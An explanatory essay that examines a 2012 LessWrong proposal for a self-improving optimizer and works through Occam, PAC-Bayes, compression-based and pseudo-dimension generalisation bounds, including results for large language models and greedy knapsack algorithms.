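# Will a simple optimizer that scores well on sample problems also do well on new ones?

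## The proposal and its assumption

An optimizer is a program that takes in a problem and returns an answer meant to score as high as possible. Route planners are optimizers, and so are the rules that adjust a neural network's weights during training. People who build or choose an optimizer can test it on only a limited number of problems before using it on others. Whether good results carry over to the new problems is a question of generalisation. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long studied generalisation in programs that make predictions, such as the label of a photograph, but the study of generalisation in optimizers is more recent.

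On 26 February 2012, a user of the online forum LessWrong called jacobt published *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, which expanded an idea that jacobt had first sketched in a comment. An oracle AI, according to the forum's reference page *Oracle AI*, is a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. jacobt wanted to develop one from a modest program that would repeatedly rewrite itself. Much of the discussion under the post concerned whether this would be safe. Whether it would work depends on the assumption that a short program that scores well on many sample problems will also score well on problems it has never seen.

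### How the design works

The design has four parts, of which only the optimizer changes: a set of training problems, an optimizer, a scorer that grades optimizers, and a loop in which the current optimizer searches for its own replacement.

A problem in this scheme consists of an answer scorer and a penalty for each computing step the optimizer uses. The scorer is a short piece of code that takes a proposed answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. jacobt restricts the system to problems whose answers a computer can check efficiently, even if finding a good answer is very slow. For example, a machine can verify in moments a mathematical proof that took years to find. The post's other examples include writing software to a formal specification, protein folding, and inventing devices that can be tested against a model of physics.

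An optimizer's score on one problem is then

score = answer score − (charge per step × steps used),

with zero as the floor. An optimizer that crashes or runs out of time also gets zero. The time limit is one divided by the charge per step, which is the point at which the charge would have used up even a perfect score.

The post illustrates this with a small case of the subset-sum problem, which is to find some numbers in a list that add up to zero. The list is 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9, and an answer names items by position, counting from 0. The scorer adds up the named items and returns 1 if the total is zero and 0 otherwise. jacobt gives items 0, 1, 3 and 4 as a correct answer because 4 + 5 − 3 − 6 = 0, but item 3 is −5, so those items sum to −2 and the scorer would return 0. The intended answer is items 0, 1, 2 and 4. Items 1 and 3 would also be correct, since 5 − 5 = 0.

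The penalty in this example is one millionth of a point per step, so the optimizer is limited to a million steps. Six items allow 63 different selections. If checking each takes 100 steps (an illustrative figure), an optimizer that tries them all takes at most 6,300 steps and scores at least 0.9937. But every added item doubles the number of selections, and with fourteen or more items the full search exceeds the limit. The optimizer receives the source code of the answer scorer, so a crude program could recognise a subset-sum problem from the code and run this search, yet be useless on any other kind of problem. A better program would need more general methods. jacobt mentions one, which is to run the scorer on various trial answers and keep a good one.

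The loop treats "write a better optimizer" as one more problem in the same format. The answers are programs, and the answer scorer is the part of the system that grades optimizers. The current optimizer works on this problem, at first for up to a million steps. If it returns a program that scores higher than it does, that program replaces it. If it fails, the loop halves the penalty per step, which doubles the time limit, and tries again. People may also submit improvements, under the same test. Somebody has to write the first optimizer by hand, which jacobt deliberately leaves open as "a really hard problem". The hope was that each replacement would also be better at finding the next one, but that needs its own evidence.

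### Two versions of the selection rule

Which programs survive depends entirely on how the system grades optimizers, and the post gives the grading rule twice. In the overview, an optimizer's grade is its average performance on the training problems minus k times the number of bits in the program. This deduction is a complexity penalty based on description length, the number of bits needed to write the program in a language fixed in advance.

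The code further down does something slightly different. It adds up the optimizer's scores on all the training problems, subtracts 0.1 times the length of the program after compression, and only then divides by the number of problems. Negative results become zero. Compression removes repetition, so a wordy program pays little more than a terse one that does the same thing. jacobt never defines the compression function; if its output counts bits, as the overview suggests, then for n training problems and a compressed length of L bits the code computes

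grade = average score − (0.1 / n) × L.

The code uses the overview's rule with k equal to 0.1/n, where n is the number of training problems. A fixed k can give exactly the same grades for any one set of training problems, but the grades differ as the set grows. If k stays fixed at 0.001, a program of 1,000 bits or more gets a grade of zero however many problems it solves, because no average can exceed 1. Under the code, that limit rises with the number of training problems. It is 10n bits, or 1,000 bits with a hundred problems and 10,000 bits with a thousand.

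The difference matters for a program that stores answers. Suppose an optimizer fails on one training problem, and we add a line containing the solution. The line adds at most one point to the total, and the code subtracts 0.1 points per bit, so the line can raise the score only if it adds fewer than ten bits. This limit is the same for ten problems or ten million. With a fixed k, the limit is 1/(kn) bits, which shrinks as the number of problems n grows. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text, but the post does not calculate whether the penalty is large enough to guarantee anything.

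### The argument for expecting success

The post argues for the assumption in only a few sentences. jacobt asks the reader to suppose that some program has a very high grade, and appeals to "a principle similar to Occam's Razor": if a simple optimizer does well on a variety of problems, it should do well on new ones too. Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The two principles differ, because Occam's razor concerns explanations of data and jacobt's concerns programs that search for answers. The post gives no derivation connecting them. jacobt's confidence also varies, from writing beside the code that high-graded optimizers will "presumably" do better on future problems to writing in the main argument that the reader "can be assured" of it.

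Without the length penalty, jacobt observes, the best optimizer would just return the best solutions that people had already found for the sample problems. Its average score would be nearly perfect, but it would be unable to solve anything itself. The penalty lowers the score of a program that stores a long table of answers, which favors programs that handle many problems by one compact method.

jacobt does not claim to know how large the penalty for complexity should be. If it is too high, the optimizer becomes "overly simple and stupid", and if it is too low, the optimizer can again rely on stored answers. jacobt suggests pilot trials that test optimizers on withheld problems, but is unsure whether any good way of balancing complexity against performance exists. In the comments, one reader objected that the proposal took for granted the hardest part of building an AI. jacobt agreed that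 it needed more theory and called it "at least plausible" that some trade-off would work.

In another exchange in the comments, a reader pointed out that no optimizer can keep doing better on every possible set of problems. jacobt conceded that the training problems must be "somewhat similar" to the ones the optimizer will meet later, but maintained that if they were varied enough, only very general techniques could score well. This position is narrower and more careful than the post's, because it makes the assumption depend on how closely the training problems resemble future ones and how varied they are. Neither property appears in the formula for the grade.

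### Terms for stating the assumption exactly

Predicting how an optimizer will do on "new problems" requires specifying where the problems come from. A problem distribution is a source of problems and the probability of each. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2015) sets out the standard formal picture. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that, with high probability, a choice made from a sample is close to the best available.) There is one kind of computational problem, such as sorting a list, and an unknown distribution over cases of it. A learning procedure uses cases drawn independently from that distribution to choose one algorithm from a given class, then applies it to future cases from the same distribution. Success can be measured by running time or solution quality. jacobt's proposal fits this picture if the class is greatly widened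 to contain all programs and the cases to include every sort of checkable problem.

The training problems are the finite sample on which the system grades and selects optimizers. An optimizer's training score is its average over that sample, and its expected score is the average it would get over unlimited new problems from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the expected score, so an optimizer that averages 0.90 on the training problems and would average 0.60 on new ones has a gap of 0.30. Textbooks usually measure error, where lower is better, so they subtract in the opposite order. Overfitting means raising the training score in ways that do not carry over to new problems.

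The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains overfitting with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to every past paper. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90% of questions right. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser gets 100%. If the questions are new, the other student may still get 90%, while the memoriser can't answer them. An optimizer made of stored answers would likewise do well on the sample problems and fail on new ones, and we couldn't tell this from its training score alone.

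A small gap doesn't prove that a program is good either. A program that returns nonsense on every problem scores zero on both the training problems and new ones, so its gap is zero. The expected score on new problems equals the training score minus the gap, so jacobt's assumption requires both a high training score and a small gap. The complexity penalty is meant to reduce the gap but can also lower the training score, so setting it requires balancing the two.

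Nobody can compute the expected score exactly, because nobody has the endless stream of problems. The usual substitute is the score on held-out problems, which serve only to test the optimizer after it has been selected. Dive into Deep Learning notes that, for an optimizer that is already fixed, this means estimating an average. The training score is not a fair estimate, because the system picked the optimizer for its high training score. In jacobt's pilot trials, the withheld problems help set the penalty, so they take part in selection and a fair estimate requires another set. For this reason, practitioners commonly split their data into three parts, for training, choosing settings and final testing.

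All of this assumes that the new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. According to the textbook, if such a shift is possible, one can say nothing about generalisation without a further assumption about how the two distributions are related.

### What researchers usually mean by an optimizer

Most of the experiments relevant to the assumption involve a much narrower kind of optimizer than jacobt had in mind. In neural-network training, a loss function measures how badly the network is doing, and its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to update the weights. Engineers wrote the common rules, such as Adam, by hand. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues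 proposed learning the rule instead. They trained a recurrent neural network to produce the updates, and reported that it beat hand-designed rules on the problems it was trained for and carried over to new ones "with similar structure".

Such a rule is called a learned optimizer, and training it on a set of problems is called meta-training. Researchers usually call these problems "tasks". In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) use a small neural network that takes in information about a weight's gradients and returns a change to that weight. They meta-trained it on four image-classification problems, with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, then used it to train much larger image classifiers, language models and programs that play Atari games. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) also tests its learned optimizer on unseen problems,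 ranging from training language models to classifying the nodes of a graph.

These applications are varied, but in each one the optimizer receives a gradient and uses it to change a list of numbers. An update rule of this kind could not work on the subset-sum problem in jacobt's example, because the scorer returns only 1 or 0 and supplies no gradient. It could not prove a theorem either. Evidence that a rule learned on tiny pictures also trains language models is therefore evidence about transfer within one family of problems, however broad that family looks.

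The experiments also leave out much of jacobt's selection rule. Moudgil and colleagues choose the form of the network themselves and meta-train it to lower the average loss over a training run, and the objective they describe has no penalty for description length. On each new problem, they also try seven learning rates (the overall size of the steps) and report the best result, whereas jacobt's optimizer would have to work without such tuning. A success in this setting therefore doesn't settle the wider claim, though a failure is somewhat stronger evidence against it, because the wider claim requires transfer between much less similar problems. A defender could still reply that the experiments lacked the length penalty.

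Some work comes closer to the wide sense. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) covers families of optimization problems that differ only in their parameters, as well as inverse problems, which involve reconstructing a signal or image from indirect measurements. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a program that uses a language model to improve other programs by any given measure of quality, then applied it to its own code. This is recognisably jacobt's loop. However, description length means something odd here, because the program can be short by relying heavily on a very large language model, which isn't included in a count of the program's own bits.

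### Separate questions within the assumption

"It will do well on new problems" can mean several things, and evidence for one reading may be worthless for another.

The weakest version of the assumption is that the optimizer will do well on new problems from the same source as the training problems. This can fail only if the sample is unrepresentative or the selection process chose an optimizer that suits chance features of the sample. Both risks are statistical and can be bounded mathematically.

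"New problems" can also mean problems from a different source, which is a more demanding test. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024), which studies optimizers for programs that learn by trial and error, tests unseen problems from the training distribution separately from problems outside it. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) uses "generalization performance" to mean performance on problems that differ from the meta-training distribution, and finds it generally poor. That finding does not cover new problems from the same source. More recent learned optimizers such as Celo2 do considerably better on problems that differ from those they were trained on.

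The uses that jacobt lists require the demanding reading. People who want a protein folded or a theorem proved turn to a powerful optimizer because their problem is unlike those already solved, so it is not a random draw from the pool that supplied the training set. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that evaluators of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, should look for success on problems that the system has never encountered in any similar form, rather than on further examples from a fixed distribution. They picture a ring around each training example, with no test example allowed inside. The convenient statistics of the same-source case no longer apply under that standard.

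An optimizer can score well without solving the problem, and in network training this can happen without any trickery. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (2023) distinguishes how well an optimizer lowers the training loss of a network it has not seen before from how accurate that network is on data outside its own training set. An optimizer may lower training loss just as well on new networks and still produce networks that misclassify new pictures.

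The subset-sum example is a plainer case, because its scorer never checks whether an answer repeats an item. The answer "2,2,2,5" uses −3 three times and 9 once, which sums to zero, so it receives the full mark of 1 even though a subset can include each item only once. If every subset-sum scorer in the problem distribution had this omission, an optimizer that came to rely on repeated items could get equally high scores on training and held-out problems, with no generalisation gap, even though many of its answers would be wrong.

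## What a short program's score guarantees

jacobt appealed to something like Occam's razor without deriving it, but a suitable derivation had existed since the 1980s. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also a method of learning, in the PAC sense introduced earlier. Their theorem concerns rules that classify examples. The argument behind it needs only that each candidate program gets a bounded number on each randomly drawn case, and an optimizer's score on a problem is such a number. The argument therefore carries over to optimizers, and it limits the generalisation gap in terms of the program's length and the number of training problems.

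This derivation follows lecture notes by Nowak and Haupt (2004), *Error Bounds in Countably Infinite Spaces*, but uses scores instead of losses. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) calls the same idea "minimum description length" and describes it as a formal justification of Occam's razor. Let N be the number of training problems, K the length of a program in bits, and d the failure probability we accept for the guarantee. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the problems are drawn independently from one distribution.

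### From one program to all of them

Take a single optimizer that somebody wrote before seeing any of the training problems. Its training average differs from its expected score only through the luck of the draw, and large differences are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, puts a number on this. The probability that the training average exceeds the expected score by g or more is at most

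e^(−2Ng²).

With 1,000 problems and a gap of 0.05, this is e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

The calculation doesn't hold for an optimizer chosen for its high score. If a search tries a thousand optimizers, the inequality allows about seven of them to be that lucky, and a search for high scores will tend to pick one of those. We need a limit that holds for every program at once, so that it covers whichever one the search picks.

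To get one, we divide the error probability d among all possible programs and give shorter programs larger shares. A program of K bits gets d × 2^(−K). With d at 0.05, the share of a 10-bit program is about 1 in 20,000, and each further bit halves it. We then set Hoeffding's expression equal to the program's share,

e^(−2Ng²) = d × 2^(−K),

and solve for g:

g = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2N)).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The probability that a given K-bit program has a gap larger than this is at most that program's share.

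The shares must add up to at most d. There are 2^K strings of K bits, so if every string were a program, the shares for each length would already add up to d, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Using a language in which no program is the beginning of another solves this, and an end marker on every program is enough to ensure it. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−K) for all programs in such a language add up to at most 1.

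In the lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz proves this by imagining a fair coin tossed repeatedly, with 1 written for heads and 0 for tails, until the sequence is a complete program. A particular K-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−K). Each run of tosses can produce at most one program, so the probabilities of all the programs cannot add up to more than 1.

The last step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The chance that any program at all exceeds its limit is therefore at most the sum of the shares, which is at most d. So with probability at least 1 − d, every program satisfies

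generalisation gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2N)).

This is the Occam bound. It covers every program in the language, including those nobody tried, so it holds no matter how many candidates the search scored on the same problems or how it found the program.

Cosma Shalizi argues in the note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that short programs get this guarantee only because there are few of them. Anyone who finds a good short program has searched a small space. The proof does not assume that short programs are more sensible than long ones, and a small collection of very long programs, chosen in advance, would have an equally good guarantee.

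### The price in training problems

With d at 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3.0, and a 200-bit program needs about 7,100 training problems to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. But 200 bits is only 25 characters of text, hardly enough for a useful optimizer. A program of 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, needs about 277,000 problems. At this gap, each extra bit of program adds about 35 problems to the number required.

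Raising confidence takes few extra problems compared with narrowing the gap. Reducing d from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million requires as many extra problems as adding 16 bits to the program would, while halving the gap requires four times as many problems in total.

Checking a single finished optimizer takes far fewer problems if they are held out. The guarantee has to cover only one program, so K drops out of the formula. About 150 held-out problems guarantee, with the same 95% confidence, that the expected score is no more than 0.1 below the held-out average, even if the program is a gigabyte long. The Occam bound is useful earlier, during the search, because it limits the gap of every candidate without needing fresh problems for each.

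### Programs with perfect scores

A program that gets full marks on every training problem earns a better guarantee. Suppose an optimizer's expected score is 1 − q. It can lose at most one point on any problem, so it must fall short of full marks on at least a fraction q of problems. Its chance of full marks on N independent problems is therefore at most (1 − q)^N, which is no more than e^(−qN). Setting this equal to the program's share of the error probability gives

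q = (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / N.

With probability at least 1 − d, every program with a perfect training score has an expected score of at least 1 − q. The formula for q no longer contains a square root, so ten times as many training problems reduce the possible shortfall to a tenth.

| Program length | Problems for a gap of 0.1, any training score | Problems for a gap of 0.1, perfect training score |
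|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 7,100 | 1,400 |
| 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes) | 277,000 | 55,000 |
| 8 million bits (1 megabyte) | 277 million | 55 million |

The saving is fivefold at a gap of 0.1 and fiftyfold at a gap of 0.01. For gaps above 0.5, the general bound is better, but a guarantee that weak is of little use.

The theorem of Blumer and colleagues covers only perfect scores, because it requires a rule that fits every observation. A procedure that always returns such a rule, of limited complexity, is called an Occam algorithm. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) stresses that this setting is narrow, since the samples must be noiseless, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, credits Board and Pitt (1990) with a partial converse. They showed that an Occam algorithm can learn any PAC-learnable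 class of rules, provided that adding a list of exceptions to a rule in the class always gives another rule in the class. For such classes, requiring limited complexity does not, in principle, reduce what can be learned.

No optimizer in the 2012 design can get a perfect score, because every computing step lowers the score slightly. But we could count any score above 0.99 as a pass. By the same argument, an optimizer that passed all N training problems would then fail at most a fraction q of new ones.

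### The 2012 penalty measured against the bounds

The code in *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* grades an optimizer by subtracting 0.1 × L / N from its average score, where L is the optimizer's compressed length. If this deduction were as large as the Occam bound, then with probability at least 1 − d, the optimizer's expected score on new problems would be at least its grade. We can check directly whether the deduction is that large, but the result depends on whether L counts bytes or bits.

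For an optimizer that compresses to 1,000 bytes and has 10,000 training problems, the deduction is 0.01 if L counts bytes, but the general bound allows a gap of 0.53. With a training average of 0.91, the optimizer would get a grade of 0.90, while the bound guarantees an expected score of only 0.38. If L counts bits, the deduction is 0.08, which is still far too small to cover the gap.

More problems make the mismatch worse, because the deduction shrinks as 1/N and the general bound only as 1/√N. With a million problems, the deduction in bytes is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.053, so the bound is about 500 times the deduction, up from about 50 times before.

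jacobt's deduction has the same linear form as the perfect-scorer bound, so its form suits that special case, but its coefficient is far too small. The bound deducts ln 2, or about 0.69, points of total score per bit, plus about three points per program at d = 0.05. The code deducts 0.1 points per unit of length, which is about 7 times too small if the unit is a bit and about 55 times too small if it is a byte.

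The general bound is 1, and so guarantees nothing, once a program's length reaches about 2.9 bits per training problem. The code's limit on length is 10 bits per problem, or 80 if the unit is a byte.

A penalty below the bound removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the selected optimizer will fail. The Occam bound has to hold for every problem distribution and every program at once, and a particular program's actual gap may be close to zero. jacobt's optimizers might generalise well under the original penalty, but the evidence for that would have to come from another source, such as held-out problems.

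Raising the penalty to the bound could also favor the kind of "overly simple" optimizer that worried jacobt. Suppose the code subtracted 0.69 per bit and had 10,000 training problems. A 1,000-byte optimizer that solved every problem would lose about 0.55 from its average score because of its length. It would then rank below a 100-byte optimizer that averaged only 0.51 before the penalty.

Shalev-Shwartz considers a rule that picks the program with the best training score after subtracting the bound as a penalty. The chosen program's expected score falls short of any other program's by at most roughly that other program's penalty. This penalty shrinks as the number of problems grows, so if a good optimizer exists, the rule will eventually pick one nearly as good. The number of problems it needs depends on the good optimizer's length, which nobody knows in advance.

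### Whether it pays to store answers

Whether the penalty stops optimizers from storing answers also depends on whether the code counts bytes or bits. A correct answer to the post's subset-sum problem, such as "0,1,2,4", has seven characters. If the code counts bytes, storing the answer adds a penalty of at most 0.7 points and earns up to 1 point, so it can raise the grade. If the code counts bits, the penalty is up to 5.6 points, and storing the answer lowers the grade.

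The optimizer also has to recognise the problem before it can return the stored answer. It could compute a short fingerprint of the scorer's source code and look it up in a table. The lookup code appears only once, so its length is shared among all the stored answers, but each entry may need its own fingerprint. If length is counted in bytes, a two-byte fingerprint raises the penalty for a seven-character entry to 0.9 points, and a third byte cancels the whole gain.

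Counting in bits still doesn't rule out memorising, because a program can store answers more compactly than as text. The subset-sum list has six items, so six bits are enough to record which ones belong to the answer. Those bits lower the score by 0.6 points, which leaves just under four bits for matching the entry to its problem. A yes-or-no answer takes only one bit, and storing it gains half a point on average over guessing, for a penalty of 0.1 points.

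If each bit carried the 0.69-point penalty that applies to perfect scorers, neither trade would be worthwhile. The penalty for the six bits would be about 4.2 points, and the penalty for the single bit would be more than the half point it gains.

Stored answers are much less of a worry when they are long. A formal proof or a protein structure may well take thousands of bits, and even at the per-byte penalty, storing a thousand bits lowers the score by 12.5 points and gains at most one point in return. But an optimizer might store a hint instead, such as the random starting point from which its search happens to succeed on a given problem. A hint can be very short even when the answer is long, and it is useless on new problems.

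### What the guarantee requires

The bound holds only if the training problems are drawn independently, and jacobt's would not be, because people would choose them to cover a wide range of the problems they care about. A hundred small variants of one puzzle might provide little more evidence than one puzzle does, but someone applying the formula naively would count them as a hundred. The bound also requires new problems to come from the same source as the training problems, so it does not cover the more demanding uses described earlier.

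The general bound requires scores to have fixed limits, as the 2012 scorer's do. If scores could range over an interval of width 10, the bound would be ten times as large.

The programming language and compression method must be fixed before anyone sees the training problems. Otherwise, someone could see which program scored best and then invent a language in which that program is one bit long. The choice among languages fixed in advance also affects every program's length. The guarantee still holds for compressed programs, because a compressed file is a description in another language, though it needs a few extra bits to mark where it ends.

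The bound holds for any programming language fixed in advance, even one that includes large libraries. It therefore still applies when the Self-Taught Optimizer uses a language model, if we treat the model as part of the language. But the model must not have learned from the training problems, and a model trained on much of the public web may well have seen any well-known puzzle.

Even when every condition is met, the bound only measures how far a training score can be trusted. It is not evidence that a short program with a high score exists, or that a search could find one in reasonable time.

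### Extending the bound to large models

Neural networks take up millions or billions of bits, so the simple form of the bound is useless for most of them. But the shares of the error probability don't have to depend on length. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) prove the same result for any prior, meaning any assignment of shares that add up to 1 and are fixed before anyone sees the data. If a program's share is P, the term K ln 2 becomes ln(1/P), so a program with a large share gets a tight guarantee even if it is long.

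PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from single programs to random choices among programs. The learner fixes a prior distribution P, looks at the data, and then picks a second distribution Q, from which it draws the program it will use. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − d, the average gap under Q is at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/d)) / (2N)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one program whose prior weight was 2^(−K), the divergence is K ln 2, which gives the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term.

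This helps when many similar programs work about equally well. Specifying a network's weights exactly takes many bits. But if small changes to the weights don't hurt performance, Q can spread over many nearby good weights, and a broad Q can be much closer to P than a single exact choice is. The guarantee then applies to a network drawn at random from Q, not to any particular network. For algorithms with only a few adjustable settings, there are other bounds based on directly counting the settings' effects instead of measuring the program's length.

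### Compression bounds for language models

Several groups of researchers have tried to compress single, fixed language models far enough to prove non-vacuous bounds, which guarantee better performance than random guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues reported the first such bounds for language models. The usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability near zero. They limited the loss by mixing each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also treated whole documents as the data points, because the tokens within a document are not independent.

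Lotfi and colleagues' main model had 124 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it so that a much shorter list of numbers determined all its weights, then stored those numbers at low precision. This guaranteed a loss on new text of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and an error rate in predicting the next token of at most 96.41%, compared with 99.99%. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on withheld text was 10.53 bits per token. The same architecture trained normally had a loss of only 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing.

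A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), extends the guarantee to models that people use. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a related inequality that allows for dependence between successive tokens, so each token counts as a data point. The paper applies this method to versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models stored at two bits per weight, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

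| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee here because its size weakens the bound more than its better accuracy strengthens it. The guarantee is also narrower than the one for documents. It covers new next tokens drawn after passages already in the dataset, but not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that text usually has many plausible continuations, so a model that had only memorized the original ones would do badly on this measure.

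*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the token-level bound by accounting for how much a model's loss varies from token to token. The new bound has one term proportional to the complexity per token and another proportional to the variation in the loss times the square root of that complexity. When the variation is small, the linear term dominates, much as it does for a program with a perfect score.

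In the worked example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in three bits. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the gap is at most about 1.8. A bound would become vacuous at about 11.

They also computed the bound for Pythia, a family of openly published models, at four bits per parameter. The bound improved with model size, although they had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because reducing it to four bits didn't work. The improvement came from losses that varied less and from smaller errors in storing the weights. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the terms that contribute most to the bound did not shrink as the models grew.

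Finzi and colleagues separately estimated how much information training puts into a model by comparing its losses during training with its final loss. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models contained less information per training token. For all the models tested, using this estimate as the measure of complexity gave worse bounds than counting stored bits, but the trends suggest that it would start to give better ones at 20 to 30 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't explain why the information grows so slowly, and that their guarantee covers single tokens rather than whole passages.

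These results show that a program needn't be short in absolute terms, as long as it is short relative to its data. At two bits per weight, the largest LLaMA2 model takes up about 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens. The 1,000-byte optimizer with 10,000 problems has 0.8 bits per problem, nearly seven times as much. Every next token in a text is a data point, but each data point for jacobt's optimizer is a separate problem whose scorer somebody has to write or find a way to generate.

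## Guarantees for algorithms with tunable settings

The Occam bound depends on a program's length in bits, so it is awkward to apply to a program with an adjustable number. A step size, for example, can have endless digits, so its exact description may be infinitely long. Rounding the number makes the program short enough for the bound, but the rounded setting may perform quite differently from the exact one. Many practical optimizers have such settings. The manual for CPLEX, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems, describes 135 of them over 221 pages and includes the advice that users "may need to experiment".

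*A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, by Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden, replaces program length with the richness of a family of algorithms. A family is rich if changing its settings can produce many different patterns of results on the same sample of problems, so the number of digits in a setting doesn't matter. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (Balcan, 2020) surveys the field that grew from this idea.

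### A greedy algorithm with one setting

In the knapsack problem, each of n items has a value v and a weight w, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Finding the best set can take extremely long, so people often use a greedy algorithm, which ranks the items and goes down the list, adding each one that still fits. Gupta and Roughgarden study the family that ranks items by

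v / w^r,

where the setting r is zero or more. With r = 0, the algorithm ranks items by value alone, and with r = 1, by value per unit of weight.

Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items. A has value 9 and weight 8, B has value 6 and weight 5, and C has value 5 and weight 5.

| Setting r | Ranking | Items packed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.863 | A, B, C | A | 9 |
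| About 0.863 to 1.251 | B, A, C | B and C | 11 |
| Above about 1.251 | B, C, A | B and C | 11 |

Raising r from 0.862 to 0.863 increases the packed value from 9 to 11. The ranking scores of A and B barely change, but B overtakes A, and once B is in the knapsack there is no room for A. With more items, one such swap can change every later choice. At r = 1.251, C also overtakes A, but this makes no difference because A no longer fits.

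Items i and j swap places where their ranking scores are equal. Solving for r gives

r = ln(v_i / v_j) / ln(w_i / w_j),

so each pair has at most one such breakpoint. Items of equal weight, such as B and C, never swap. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one knapsack problem has at most n(n − 1)/2 breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints the ranking stays the same, and so does the packing. With 100 items, there are at most 4,950 breakpoints and 4,951 different results, although r can take infinitely many values.

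### From breakpoints to a sample size

On N training problems, the breakpoints of all the problems together divide the values of r into at most

M = N × n(n − 1)/2 + 1

ranges, and all the settings in a range give identical results on the whole sample. For 1,000 problems with 100 items each, M is about 5 million. If we could choose among 4,951 results separately for each problem, there would be 4,951^1000 combinations. Severe overfitting needs that kind of freedom, because the setting has to suit chance features of many problems at once.

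We can't simply apply the union bound to the M ranges, because the breakpoints depend on which problems are in the sample. The usual proof gets around this by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one of the same size. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard form of the result is that with probability at least 1 − d, every setting satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ √(2 ln M / N) + √(ln(1/d) / (2N)).

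If the score is the packed value divided by the total value of all the items, and d is 0.05, about 5,000 training problems guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for problems with 100 items. For problems with 10,000 items, the same guarantee requires only about 7,300 training problems, close to the number the Occam bound requires for a 200-bit program.

Theorists usually measure the richness of a family of algorithms by its pseudo-dimension. Given a set of problems with a threshold score for each, a setting passes the problems on which it scores above the threshold and fails the rest. The family shatters the set if, for some choice of thresholds, its settings can produce every possible pattern of passes and fails. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

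A set of m problems has 2^m patterns of passes and fails, but with n items the greedy family can produce at most m × n(n − 1)/2 + 1 of them. Shattering 17 problems would take all 131,072 patterns, and with 100 items the family can produce at most 84,151, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 16. The same calculation gives at most 30 for 10,000 items, and the limit grows with the logarithm of n.

For scores between 0 and H and a family of pseudo-dimension D, it is enough to have

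N = c × (H/g)² × (D + ln(1/d))

training problems, where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With probability at least 1 − d, every setting's training average is then within g of its expected score. D plays the part that program length played in the Occam bound. The setting with the best training average also has an expected score within 2g of the best in the family, because its training average may be up to g too high and the best setting's up to g too low.

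### Why the number of pieces matters more than the jumps

The number of breakpoints doesn't depend on how far the score jumps at each one. A jump from 0 to 1 and a jump from 0.50 to 0.51 both add one more possible result.

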